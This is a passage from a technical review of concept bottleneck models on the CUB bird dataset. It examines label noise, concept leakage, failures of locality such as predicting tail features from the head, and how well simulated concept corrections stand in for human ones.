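Researchers rarely test whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image, although CUB has included the part locations needed for this since 2011. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses the positions of 12 body parts, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* uses all 15, along with the labels for which parts are visible.

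## How noisy are the bird labels, and what does the noise do?

For almost one in five image-concept pairs, CUB's species-level label contradicts the label given by the worker who looked at the photograph. Four kinds of error cause these contradictions, and voting within each species corrects only one of them.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | The worker's label | The species-level label |
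|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's mistake | A worker calls a crow's black wing brown | Wrong | Usually right, because other workers outvote the mistake |
| Hidden part | Leaves cover the crow's legs | Unmarked, or a guess | A leg colour that nobody can see in the picture |
| Variation within the species | A female red-winged blackbird has a brown belly | Right | Wrong, if most of the photographs show black males |
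| Wrong species | Someone has filed a photograph of a raven under "crow" | Right for the raven | All 112 values describe crows |

CUB has only one worker's answers for each photograph, so mistakes are hard to tell from real variation. In Koh and colleagues' knee dataset, two radiologists graded the arthritis in each X-ray and a third settled the more important disagreements, but most of the individual findings had only one reader.

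### Wrong species labels

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues worked with bird experts to check CUB and ImageNet, and found that at least 4% of the class labels were wrong (*Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, 2015). They were building NABirds, a collection of 48,562 bird photographs, with volunteers who know birds well. They blame the errors on Mechanical Turk workers, who performed poorly at telling similar classes apart (quoted in *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy*, 2018). This fits how CUB was made, since a worker who isn't a birder can easily accept one sparrow as another.

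*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses corrected labels from the NABirds team to make a cleaned version of CUB called CUB++. It leaves out 252 photographs of birds that belong to none of CUB's 200 species. If 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, about 470 photographs are mislabelled, so roughly half of them show species that shouldn't be in the dataset at all. Some of the pictures that the model in *GIST* (2023) misclassified also turned out to have the wrong species label, and others showed birds of two species.

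A program that recognised every bird correctly would therefore score at most about 96% on CUB. A wrong species label also gives the photograph the wrong species' values for all 112 concepts, but this explains little of the overall disagreement. Even if the two species differed in 30 of the 112 concepts, which is a lot for species that people confuse, these errors would affect only about 1% of all image-concept pairs.

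### How often the two sets of labels agree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the workers' answers with the species-level labels for the same 112 concepts. Let $a_{ij}$ be the worker's answer for concept $j$ in photograph $i$, and $c_j^{(i)}$ the label copied from the species. The comparison uses the set $K_t$ of all pairs for which the worker's certainty score is at least $t$, where 1 means "not visible" and 4 means "definitely":

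$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,j) \in K_t} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{ij} = c_j^{(i)}\big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Agreement is about 82% when all answers count and about 84% when only the "definitely" answers do. The stricter rule discards about half of the pairs. The discarded answers therefore agree with the species-level labels about 80% of the time, so workers who were sure matched those labels only slightly more often than workers who weren't.

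An agreement of 82% leaves about 20 contradictions among the 112 concepts of each photograph. In almost two-thirds of them, the worker marked a concept as present and the species-level label is "absent". Koh and colleagues' results imply that roughly a fifth of the species-level labels are "present", which is about 22 per photograph. From these figures one can estimate what an average photograph looks like:

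| | Species-level label "present" | Species-level label "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker marked the concept | 15 | 13 |
| Worker didn't mark the concept | 7 | 77 |

Most of the agreement is on concepts that the bird doesn't have. Of the 28 concepts that the worker reports, only 15 are also marked present in the labels that a CBM trains on. A program that always answered "absent" would match about 80% of the species-level labels, so 82% agreement is only slightly better. The 80% figure depends on the share of "present" labels, which is approximate. Koh and colleagues give the average ratio of present to absent labels per concept as about 1 to 9, and a smaller overall share of "present" labels would make the 82% weaker still.

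The direction of the contradictions is some evidence of their causes. When a part is hidden and the worker leaves it unmarked, the photograph can only add to the 7. A worker who confuses two colours usually adds one contradiction of each kind, because the wrong colour is marked and the right one isn't. The excess of contradictions in which a worker marks an attribute that the species-level label lacks probably comes from questions that divided the workers. When a split vote leaves a species with no belly colour, any belly colour a worker marks contradicts the species-level label.

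Agreement is lowest for attributes that are hard to see, such as those of the wings and tail and fine details of shape. It is higher for the bird's overall colour and size. Saralajew and colleagues also found that workers chose "not visible" more often for low-agreement attributes, and they conclude that poor visibility is a main cause of the noise. That may explain why some concepts are worse than others, but hidden parts can't be responsible for most of the disagreement, because agreement was only two points higher among the "definitely" answers.

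High agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct. Size is among the attributes with higher agreement, although many photographs give no sense of scale. Workers may agree on it because they already know roughly how big a gull is.

### What 97% concept accuracy means

The first CBMs matched about 97% of CUB's species-level labels, with about four errors per photograph. A predictor that reproduced the workers' answers perfectly would match only 82% of the species-level labels and be marked wrong on about 20 concepts per photograph. To score 97%, a model must predict what is typical of the species in many cases where the worker reported something else. A model that recognises the species could score 100% by looking up its labels in the table, without examining any body part.

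Saralajew and colleagues describe 82% as the ceiling for a model that predicts the true concepts of each image. This is slightly too strong, because some of the workers' answers are wrong. If a worker has marked a black wing as brown, a model that reports black is right about the photograph and matches the species-level label. If half of all the contradictions were mistakes of this kind, a model that reported exactly what is visible would score about 91%. For it to reach 97%, five out of six contradictions would have to be workers' mistakes, leaving few to be explained by hidden parts or differences between males and females.

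CBMs that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the species-level labels matched about 95% of those labels but only 81% of the workers' answers.

### Naming the species from the answers alone

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the workers' answers alone. The classifiers received the 112 answers about each photograph, coded as 1 for present and −1 for absent, but not the photograph itself. They didn't use the species-level labels for this test because a classifier could memorise which list belongs to which species.

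The best classifier, a small neural network with two layers of 256 units, named the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The researchers also replaced uncertain answers with 0 so that the classifier couldn't use them. When they replaced only the "not visible" answers, the network still reached 37.5%, compared with 36.0% for a method based on decision trees and 32.5% for logistic regression. When they replaced everything except the "definitely" answers, accuracy fell to about 25%. The less certain answers are less reliable, but they evidently contain useful information about the species.

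The CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained named the species correctly in 76% to 80% of photographs, about twice the 37.5% figure. This doesn't prove that the models used something other than the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% only as a reference value, for two reasons. First, better labels might identify the species more often, since each answer comes from one worker and the certainty scores are subjective. Second, yes-or-no answers leave out visual detail that a network can legitimately use. For example, two sparrows may both have a brown back but in different shades, and a network could score "brown back" 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other.

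The small training set may also have lowered the classifiers' result. The usual training portion has only about 24 photographs per species, which is few for learning how 112 unreliable answers vary within a species.

### Adding random errors on purpose

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Seonghwan Park and colleagues measured the effect of noise by adding errors to the training labels. They flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" independently with a fixed probability. They used the same kinds of network as the original CBM experiments. For the main results, they used independent training, in which each half of the model learns from the dataset's labels. The table gives the CUB results in percent.

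| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Concept alignment | Task accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 99.8 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | – | 98.4 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | – | 89.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

The concept alignment score measures how well the network's internal representations match the concepts. It is high when images that share a concept have similar representations.

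Concept accuracy understates the damage. At 40% noise it is still 85.4%, although the model identifies the species of only one bird in 25. Always answering "absent" would be right about 80% of the time, so the concept predictor has lost most of what it could have learned. Even when given the correct value of every concept, the class predictor gets only 53.1% of the species right, because it learned how concepts relate to species from corrupted lists.

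The fall to 4.0% depends heavily on the training method:

| Training | Task accuracy, 20% noise | Task accuracy, 40% noise | Concept accuracy, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50.3 | 4.0 | 85.4 |
| Sequential | 59.3 | 6.1 | 85.4 |
| Joint | 69.2 | 50.1 | 57.3 |

The jointly trained model still recognises half of the birds, because its concept scores can adapt to the species. But its concept accuracy falls below what it would get by always answering "absent", and a person could learn little about a bird from the model's concept scores.

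AwA2 is less sensitive to label noise than CUB. With independent training, flipping 30% of the labels lowers task accuracy by 9.4 points on AwA2 and 51 points on CUB. One likely reason is that AwA2 has hundreds of photographs per animal, so random errors average out better.

Wrong species labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. When Park and colleagues also replaced some of the species labels with random ones, the results were almost the same as with concept errors alone. They suggest that a single linear layer is too simple to memorise many wrong species labels, and that most of the learning happens in the concept predictor.

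### The vulnerable concepts

The noise affects some concepts more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average for all 112. In their main example, Le Conte's sparrow, about 23% of the concepts are susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy is 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the others. A similar set of concepts was susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random errors, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

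In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influence the class prediction are all susceptible.

Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous than the rest. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the susceptible concepts are mostly the ones the species has. If 5% of the birds have a concept and 40% of the labels are flipped, the label will be "present" for 60% of the birds that have the concept and 40% of those that don't, or 41% of all birds. A network that can't detect this difference will tend to predict "absent", because that is still the more common label. It will be right about nearly all the absent concepts but wrong about many of the present ones. The share of susceptible concepts, 23%, is also close to the share of "present" labels in CUB.

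The named examples in the paper don't help decide between these explanations, because the names may be attached to the wrong columns of the data. The paper reports using the usual 112 concepts, but its examples include "iridescent breast" and "orange upper tail", which are not among them.

### Two remedies

The first remedy changes how the network learns. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the training loss $\ell$ small. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays small when they change slightly:

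$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell(w + \varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The idea is that a network that has memorised individual wrong labels depends on very exact weights, and SAM discourages such solutions.

SAM raised task accuracy on CUB from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. Without added noise it raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0%, so much of the benefit seems to come from better training in general. Park and colleagues write that SAM consistently outperformed two other methods for noisy labels, but in their table one of these, symmetric cross-entropy, has slightly higher task accuracy at 30% noise (27.0% against 26.6%).

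The second remedy is to correct the concepts about which the finished model is least certain. If the model gives a concept the probability $p$, its uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is greatest at $p = 0.5$. The researchers found that susceptible concepts with a larger fall in accuracy also tended to have higher uncertainty. This makes uncertainty a useful guide, because a user can calculate it without knowing the correct labels.

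At 20% noise, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%, or to 85.1% for a model trained with SAM. At 40% noise, accuracy reached only 12.4% even with SAM and uncertainty-based correction combined.

### Random errors and the errors already in CUB

Park and colleagues call the labels without added errors "clean". Since they follow the original CBM setup, these are presumably the species-level labels, which already contradict the workers on 18% of pairs. Random noise at 20% flips a similar number of labels, but it affects training differently from CUB's own errors, so the two need not do equal harm.

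Random errors vary from one photograph to the next, so they have no pattern for the network to learn. One crow may lose "black wing" and the next may gain "yellow belly". Errors in the voted labels are the same for a whole species, so the network can learn them from any feature that identifies the species, as with the "black belly" of the brown female blackbirds. The class predictor then receives the attribute list it learned for that species, and task accuracy stays high. Concept accuracy also stays high because the test labels contain the same errors.

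Park and colleagues also tested more structured errors. In one test they corrupted labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, much as a worker might confuse red with rufous. The results were similar to those with fully random flips, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at 40% noise. In another test they corrupted a photograph's concepts only if they had also changed its species label. This is closer to mistaking a raven for a crow, except that a real mix-up replaces the concepts with a complete and plausible list for the other bird. Neither test reproduces the most common situation in CUB, in which all photographs of a species share the same wrong value.

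## Can a model predict the concepts without seeing them?

A model can match CUB's species-level labels without examining the body parts they describe. If it recognises the species from the bird's head, it can predict the labels for the legs, wings and tail from what it learned about that species in training. Tests by several groups suggest that trained models often do this.

### Looking up the concepts

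The processed labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so the species determines all 112 values. Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare the predicted species to the key of a lookup table.

The table below is a made-up example with four species and five concepts.

| Species | Black wing | Yellow belly | Black legs | Notched tail | White belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | no | yes | no | no |
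| Goldfinch | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gull | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Swallow | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a photograph shows a goldfinch's head but leaves cover the rest of the bird. A network that recognises the head can output the goldfinch's row and get all five concepts right, even though none of the five features is visible.

Choosing one of four rows takes two yes-or-no decisions, however many columns there are. Choosing one of 200 species takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and that choice determines all 112 values.

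Even when the species is uncertain, the network can average the attribute rows of the likely species, weighted by their probabilities, as Indirect Attribute Prediction does for the animals in AwA. A neural network can easily learn to compute this average, and the training loss doesn't penalize it for doing so, because the loss only compares the scores with the labels.

Published results are compatible with a pure lookup. The joint CBM that Koh and colleagues trained got 20% of the species and about 3% of the concepts wrong. A lookup would produce these error rates if each wrongly chosen species differed from the right one in 17 of the 112 concepts on average. But a model that examined every body part could also produce them, so the error rates alone aren't enough to tell which method the CBM used.

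A CBM also has to predict species from concepts, which works perfectly only if no two species have the same concept list. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports that a class predictor given the dataset's own concept labels had an accuracy of 1.000. If two species had shared a list, the predictor would have given both the same name and got about 0.5% of the photographs wrong, so all 200 lists must be different. With the processed labels, a perfect species recogniser can therefore also predict every concept perfectly, and vice versa.

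Saralajew and colleagues compared models' rounded concept scores with the 200 species' lists. For a concept embedding model (CEM), the scores differed from the nearest list in an average of 3.9 of 112 concepts, and that list belonged to the correct species in 70.5% of photographs. The workers' answers differ from their own species' list in about 20 concepts. The comparison is rough because the model's figure uses the nearest list, which is at least as close as the correct one, but the model's output looks more like a species' list than a worker's description of a bird.

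### Leakage and failed locality

Leakage means that concept scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express. A model might give "black wing" a score of 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. A reader would take both scores to mean the wing is black, but the class predictor can use the difference to tell the birds apart.

Locality fails when a score depends on the wrong part of the image, such as when the score for "notched tail" depends on the head. The "wheel" classifier in the aPascal experiments had a similar problem because it had partly learned to detect metal.

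Leakage and loss of locality can occur separately. The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 might both come from the wing, where the two birds have slightly different shades of black, in which case the model has leakage but is still local. When the network in the goldfinch example gives "notched tail" a score of exactly 1, the score contains no information beyond the label, even though the network bases it on the head. A method that removes leakage therefore doesn't necessarily restore locality.

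### How a concept score can carry extra information

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The data excluded all fours and fives, so both concepts were absent from every image. A classifier given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but it reached 69% when given the scores of a trained concept predictor.

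A concept score also reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". Some digits look more like a four than others, and the class predictor can use these differences. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor on the concepts alone before they trained the class predictor, so the concept predictor was not trained to tell odd from even.

Joint training rewards a model for putting information into its concept scores that helps with the task, even if it isn't about those concepts. In one experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent values were each positive or negative, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The model was given only two of the three as concepts. When these two have opposite signs, the answer depends on the third value, so even a perfect classifier with the two true concepts can reach an area under the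 ROC curve (AUC) of only 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores contained information about the third value.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee X-rays. They trained models with just one of the ten concepts. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 in the arthritis grade, while a predictor given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so the other nine reduced the error only slightly. Models with independently trained halves did about as well as the predictor given the true concept.

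Researchers often express leakage in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C_i$ is the label of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ its score in the model and $Y$ the class, the score leaks class information when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the class, where concept scores carry more information about the class than the concept labels do, from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept carries extra information about another. As an example of the first kind, if a fifth of the species in CUB have a concept, its label provides about 0.72 bits of information about the species. A score with many decimal places could carry all 7.6 bits needed to identify one of the 200 species.

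An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the class predictor uses it. In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues combined rounded concepts with a "side channel" that passes other information to the class predictor. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the side channel makes up for the accuracy lost by rounding but makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Havasi's group also had the model predict concepts one after another, so that later predictions could use earlier ones.

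Researchers disagree about whether rounding is enough to prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to near 0.5, as it should, on data whose concepts were unrelated to the class. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much of an image's content.

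Rounding has another limitation on CUB's processed labels. The yes-or-no list already identifies the species, so a model can pass on the species perfectly using only zeros and ones.

### How a CEM gets around its own scores

A CEM gives the class predictor a vector for each concept, while displaying only a single score to the user. From the photograph, it computes one vector for the concept being present, $c_i^{+}$, and another for its being absent, $c_i^{-}$. It then mixes them according to the score $\hat{p}_i$:

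$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\, c_i^{-}.$$

In the version Saralajew and colleagues tested, each vector has 16 numbers. With 112 concepts, the class predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees only 112. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so a crow and a blackbird can each score 1 for "black wing" even though the vectors behind those scores differ. Two birds can therefore have identical displayed scores and still get different species predictions.

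To measure how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to name the species from the displayed scores alone. They also trained probes on rounded scores and, for the CEM, on the full vectors. The table gives species accuracy in percent for models trained on the species-level labels and models trained on the workers' answers.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
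|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CBM | Species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| CEM | Workers' answers | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CBM | Workers' answers | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

With species-level labels, the CEM is 7.2 points more accurate than the probe trained on its concept scores. The probe trained on its vectors recovers most of the difference, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors. The CBM also has a 3.6-point gap, even though its class predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap may arise because the CBM's class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores.

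Rounding the scores to zeros and ones makes almost no difference to the models trained on species-level labels, because the resulting pattern is enough to convey the species.

### Looking for the evidence in the picture

Margeloiu and colleagues were among the first to check which parts of a photograph CUB concept scores depend on. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. For both jointly and independently trained models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The models had predicted the concepts correctly in these examples.

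This is fairly weak evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few photographs and don't calculate how often the maps miss the relevant part. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept models, so some of the misplaced highlights could come from the method.

Saralajew and colleagues summarise later measurements that used CUB's part locations. Qihan Huang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the point where a concept's map is strongest lies near the right body part. Most concepts in standard CBMs failed this test with each of the eight image networks the team tried.

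Naveen Raman and colleagues (2025) covered parts of the bird and measured concept accuracy again. If a model's prediction of "black wing" depends on the wing, covering the wing should lower accuracy much more than covering something else. Covering either a relevant or an irrelevant region changed the accuracy of a CEM and a related model by at most 3.5 points. Sujin Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on CBMs that don't need human concept labels and found that scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

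Masking also has a weakness, because a network's output may change unpredictably when part of the picture is missing. But the scores here changed very little, which is hard to explain if they depended mostly on the covered part.

### What happens when a model sees only small patches

Saralajew and colleagues examined four design choices that could let species information into the concept scores.

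Standard image networks use features that depend on most of the picture, so the score for a wing concept can draw on the head or the background. BagNet, a network built for the purpose, computes each feature from one small square. Standard CBMs also predict all concepts from the same features, whereas the alternative is to give each concept its own. The third choice is how to calculate the score. A CBM usually multiplies a feature vector $g(x)$ by a weight vector $w_j$:

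$$s_j(x) = w_j^\top g(x) = \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert \cos\theta_j.$$

A longer feature vector can raise many concept scores at once, even if its direction fits none of the concepts better. Using only the cosine prevents this. Unlike training on the concepts alone, joint training lets the species labels influence the concept scores.

To compare these choices, the researchers built a series of models that all use the cosine. Each concept's score is its highest value anywhere in the image, so a BagNet model's score can be traced to a single patch. A linear probe then predicted the species from these scores. The table gives the results for species-level labels, in percent.

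| Part of the picture behind each feature | Features for each concept | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of it (ResNet50) | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Most of it (ResNet50) | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 20.6 |
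| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6 | 55.0 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |

When each feature is limited to 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, the species can be recovered from the model's scores with 43% accuracy, down from 72%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a local patch. Joint training raises the small-patch model's species accuracy to 55% but lowers its concept accuracy by 20 points, evidently because the species labels make the scores reflect the concepts less accurately.

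Lost shortcuts probably explain only part of the fall from 72% to 43%. The small-patch model also makes about twice as many concept errors, because no single patch can cover a long bill or a large wing pattern. The species-level lists identify the species, so a model that predicts them less accurately will tend to carry less species information too. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that ResNet50 and BagNet may differ in more than patch size.

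They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that classifiers reached with only the workers' answers. This similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the small-patch model learned the species-level lists, and predicting those perfectly would identify every bird.

The evidence about the length of the feature vector is weaker, because it comes from a separate experiment with a poor model. Removing the effect of length cut that model's species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. But even before the change, its concept accuracy was only 82.8%, not much better than always answering "absent".

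### The head as a substitute for the wing and tail

A model that uses small patches can still rely on the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the 33-pixel model's highest-scoring patch for a concept was near the body part that concept describes. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, in a picture 224 pixels wide. They included only cases where the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted that the concept was present. The table shows the percentage of correct patches.

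| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on workers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is the shortcut in the goldfinch example. The head is often the best clue to the species, and all birds of a species have the same tail label, so the model can predict that label more reliably from a patch of the head than from a patch of the tail.

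The workers' answers make other parts of the bird less useful for predicting a concept, because two birds of the same species can have different labels. If one crow has "black legs" and another doesn't, the model can't predict the difference from the head. The model gets much better at finding the body and wing, but it still rarely finds the tail or the legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

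The researchers also blurred the part that each concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. In the small-patch model trained on species-level labels, where scores range from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.44. It was 0.76 for concepts describing the head but only 0.14 for those describing other parts, which again suggests that the model was using the head.

Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by just 0.034. The effect of blurring an unrelated part differed by only 0.003. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so it affected the information that the class predictor uses while barely changing the displayed scores. A user who saw the species change from crow to blackbird would often find no explanation in the concepts.

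A score can stay close to 1 even after a network has lost a lot of evidence. Because the scales differ, it is also unfair to compare 0.44 directly with 0.034, and Saralajew and colleagues compare results only within each model.

### Do per-image labels solve the problem?

With per-image labels, a model can't get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its values, because images of the same species can have different labels. Recognising the species still helps, because when a bird's legs aren't visible, the best prediction of the worker's answer is the usual answer for that species.

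The accuracies in the earlier table reflect this. The CBM trained on the workers' answers named 58.2% of the birds correctly, and a probe on its scores did nearly as well. This is well above the 37.5% that the true answers support, so the scores must contain information that those yes-or-no answers don't, some of which may be legitimate visual detail. Rounding the CBM's scores lowered the probe's accuracy by 5.1 points, and rounding the CEM's lowered it by 13.5 points, so the fine differences between scores do carry information about the species here. The CEM's own predictions were also 15.3 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, about twice the gap with species-level labels.

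The workers' answers are also difficult to learn from. Both models matched only about 80% of them on test photographs. They matched more of the species-level labels (84%), even though they had never trained on those. Networks tend to average out individual workers' mistakes, which would bring their predictions closer to what is typical of the species. The small-patch model trained on the same answers matched only 75% of them but had a higher AUC (0.70, compared with 0.67 for the CEM and 0.64 for the CBM), so it was better at ranking photographs by a concept but worse at deciding whether the concept was present.

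### Swapping parts between models

To test reliability, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint CBMs from different random starting points, then combined one model's concept predictor with another's class predictor. If each model had its own code, in which a "black wing" score of 0.7 means "blackbird", another model's class predictor wouldn't be able to use it.

On CUB, the original pairs identified 70.7% of the birds and the swapped pairs 70.2%. The researchers also showed that their test can detect a private code. On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, they gave the concept labels very little weight in training. The original pairs still classified 99.6% of the pictures correctly, but the swapped pairs classified 20.5% correctly, about chance for five classes.

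The CUB result is good evidence that models given strong concept supervision don't develop private codes. It is little evidence about locality, because all five models learned the same 200 lists. Suppose one concept predictor detects a notched tail from the tail itself, while another recognises a goldfinch by its head and infers the notched tail. Both give "notched tail" a score near 1 for a goldfinch, so either will work with any of the five class predictors. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that a model trained on concept labels can still use the background as evidence for wings if the two always appear together.

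One of their examples even looks as if the predictors inferred features from a guess at the species. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and an "all-purpose" bill probabilities of 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93, in the same order. Leg colour and bill shape are separate features, yet their probabilities rise and fall together across the predictors. This would happen if each predictor had leaned towards one of two black species and filled in both features to match. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, and a single photograph can't establish it.

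### When some leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage altogether. In most real tasks, the concept list leaves out information that helps predict the class. This missing information is $I(Y; X \mid C)$, what the image $X$ reveals about the class $Y$ beyond the concepts $C$. A model that passes on only the concepts loses it and will be less accurate.

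He calls leakage benign if it supplies this missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong class predictions made after all concepts are set to their correct values.

His main experiment uses a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A CBM with independently trained halves, which has little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units, trained with the new term, identified 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well. The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species in the first model were also among the five largest weights in the second, despite its 500 extra units. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0.

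This argument is strong for tasks with incomplete concept lists, but the 112 species-level concepts usually used with CUB are complete. Each species has a unique combination of concept labels, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is zero, and a model that predicted all 112 labels perfectly could identify every bird's species without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the full CUB list as complete for this reason.

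Saralajew and colleagues, however, call CUB incomplete because they consider only what a photograph shows. Two sparrow species can have the same visible attributes, and a picture of a bird's head doesn't show the tail. If a model reports only visible concepts, it may well need other visual information to identify the species, and Espinosa Zarlenga's argument then applies. The full list of concepts is complete only for a model that also predicts the ones the photograph doesn't show.

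Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments don't test locality, because they measure concept predictions against species-level labels, and a model that inferred the tail from the head would get full credit. He considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them out of his defence of leakage.

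## Do simulated corrections show what a person could correct?

Simulated corrections show how a model's species prediction changes when its concept values change, but on CUB they overstate what a person could contribute. The program copies its corrections from the species-level labels, which can describe features that the photograph hides or contradicts. Real people's answers have helped less, and some have turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

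### How a program stands in for a person

Koh and colleagues had in mind an expert who notices a wrong concept and fixes it. They simulated the expert with an oracle, a program that returns the dataset's label for any concept. For each test photograph of a bird, the program randomly picks one of the 28 questions, such as wing colour. It replaces the model's values for all the concepts under that question with the species' labels, and the class predictor then predicts the species again. The program repeats this with another question.

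The replacement value is not obvious in jointly and sequentially trained models, because their class predictor takes raw scores, which can be any number, rather than zeros and ones. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores on the training images for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

Their paper gives two different rules for hidden parts. According to the main text, the program leaves the model's prediction unchanged if the part isn't visible, but according to the appendix, it sets every concept of that part to 0, whatever the species-level label. If a black tern's wing is out of view, the first rule keeps the model's prediction, while the second gives the class predictor a 0 for every wing colour, including black.

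The second rule, which sets hidden concepts to 0, can greatly increase the species error. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested it on CUB photographs for which a model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level, probably because the class predictor learned from complete lists of attributes, in which 0 means "absent" and no value means "can't tell".

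### How much the corrections help

Koh and colleagues found that corrections substantially improved accuracy on CUB, although a large gain took several questions. They suspect that many of the randomly chosen questions were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

Shin and colleagues compared correcting concepts in random order with correcting the model's most uncertain concepts first. The table shows how many corrections each method needed to halve the species error on CUB.

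| What the program corrects at a time | Random order | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 43 of 112 | 12 of 112 |
| All concepts under one question | 11 of 28 | 7 of 28 |

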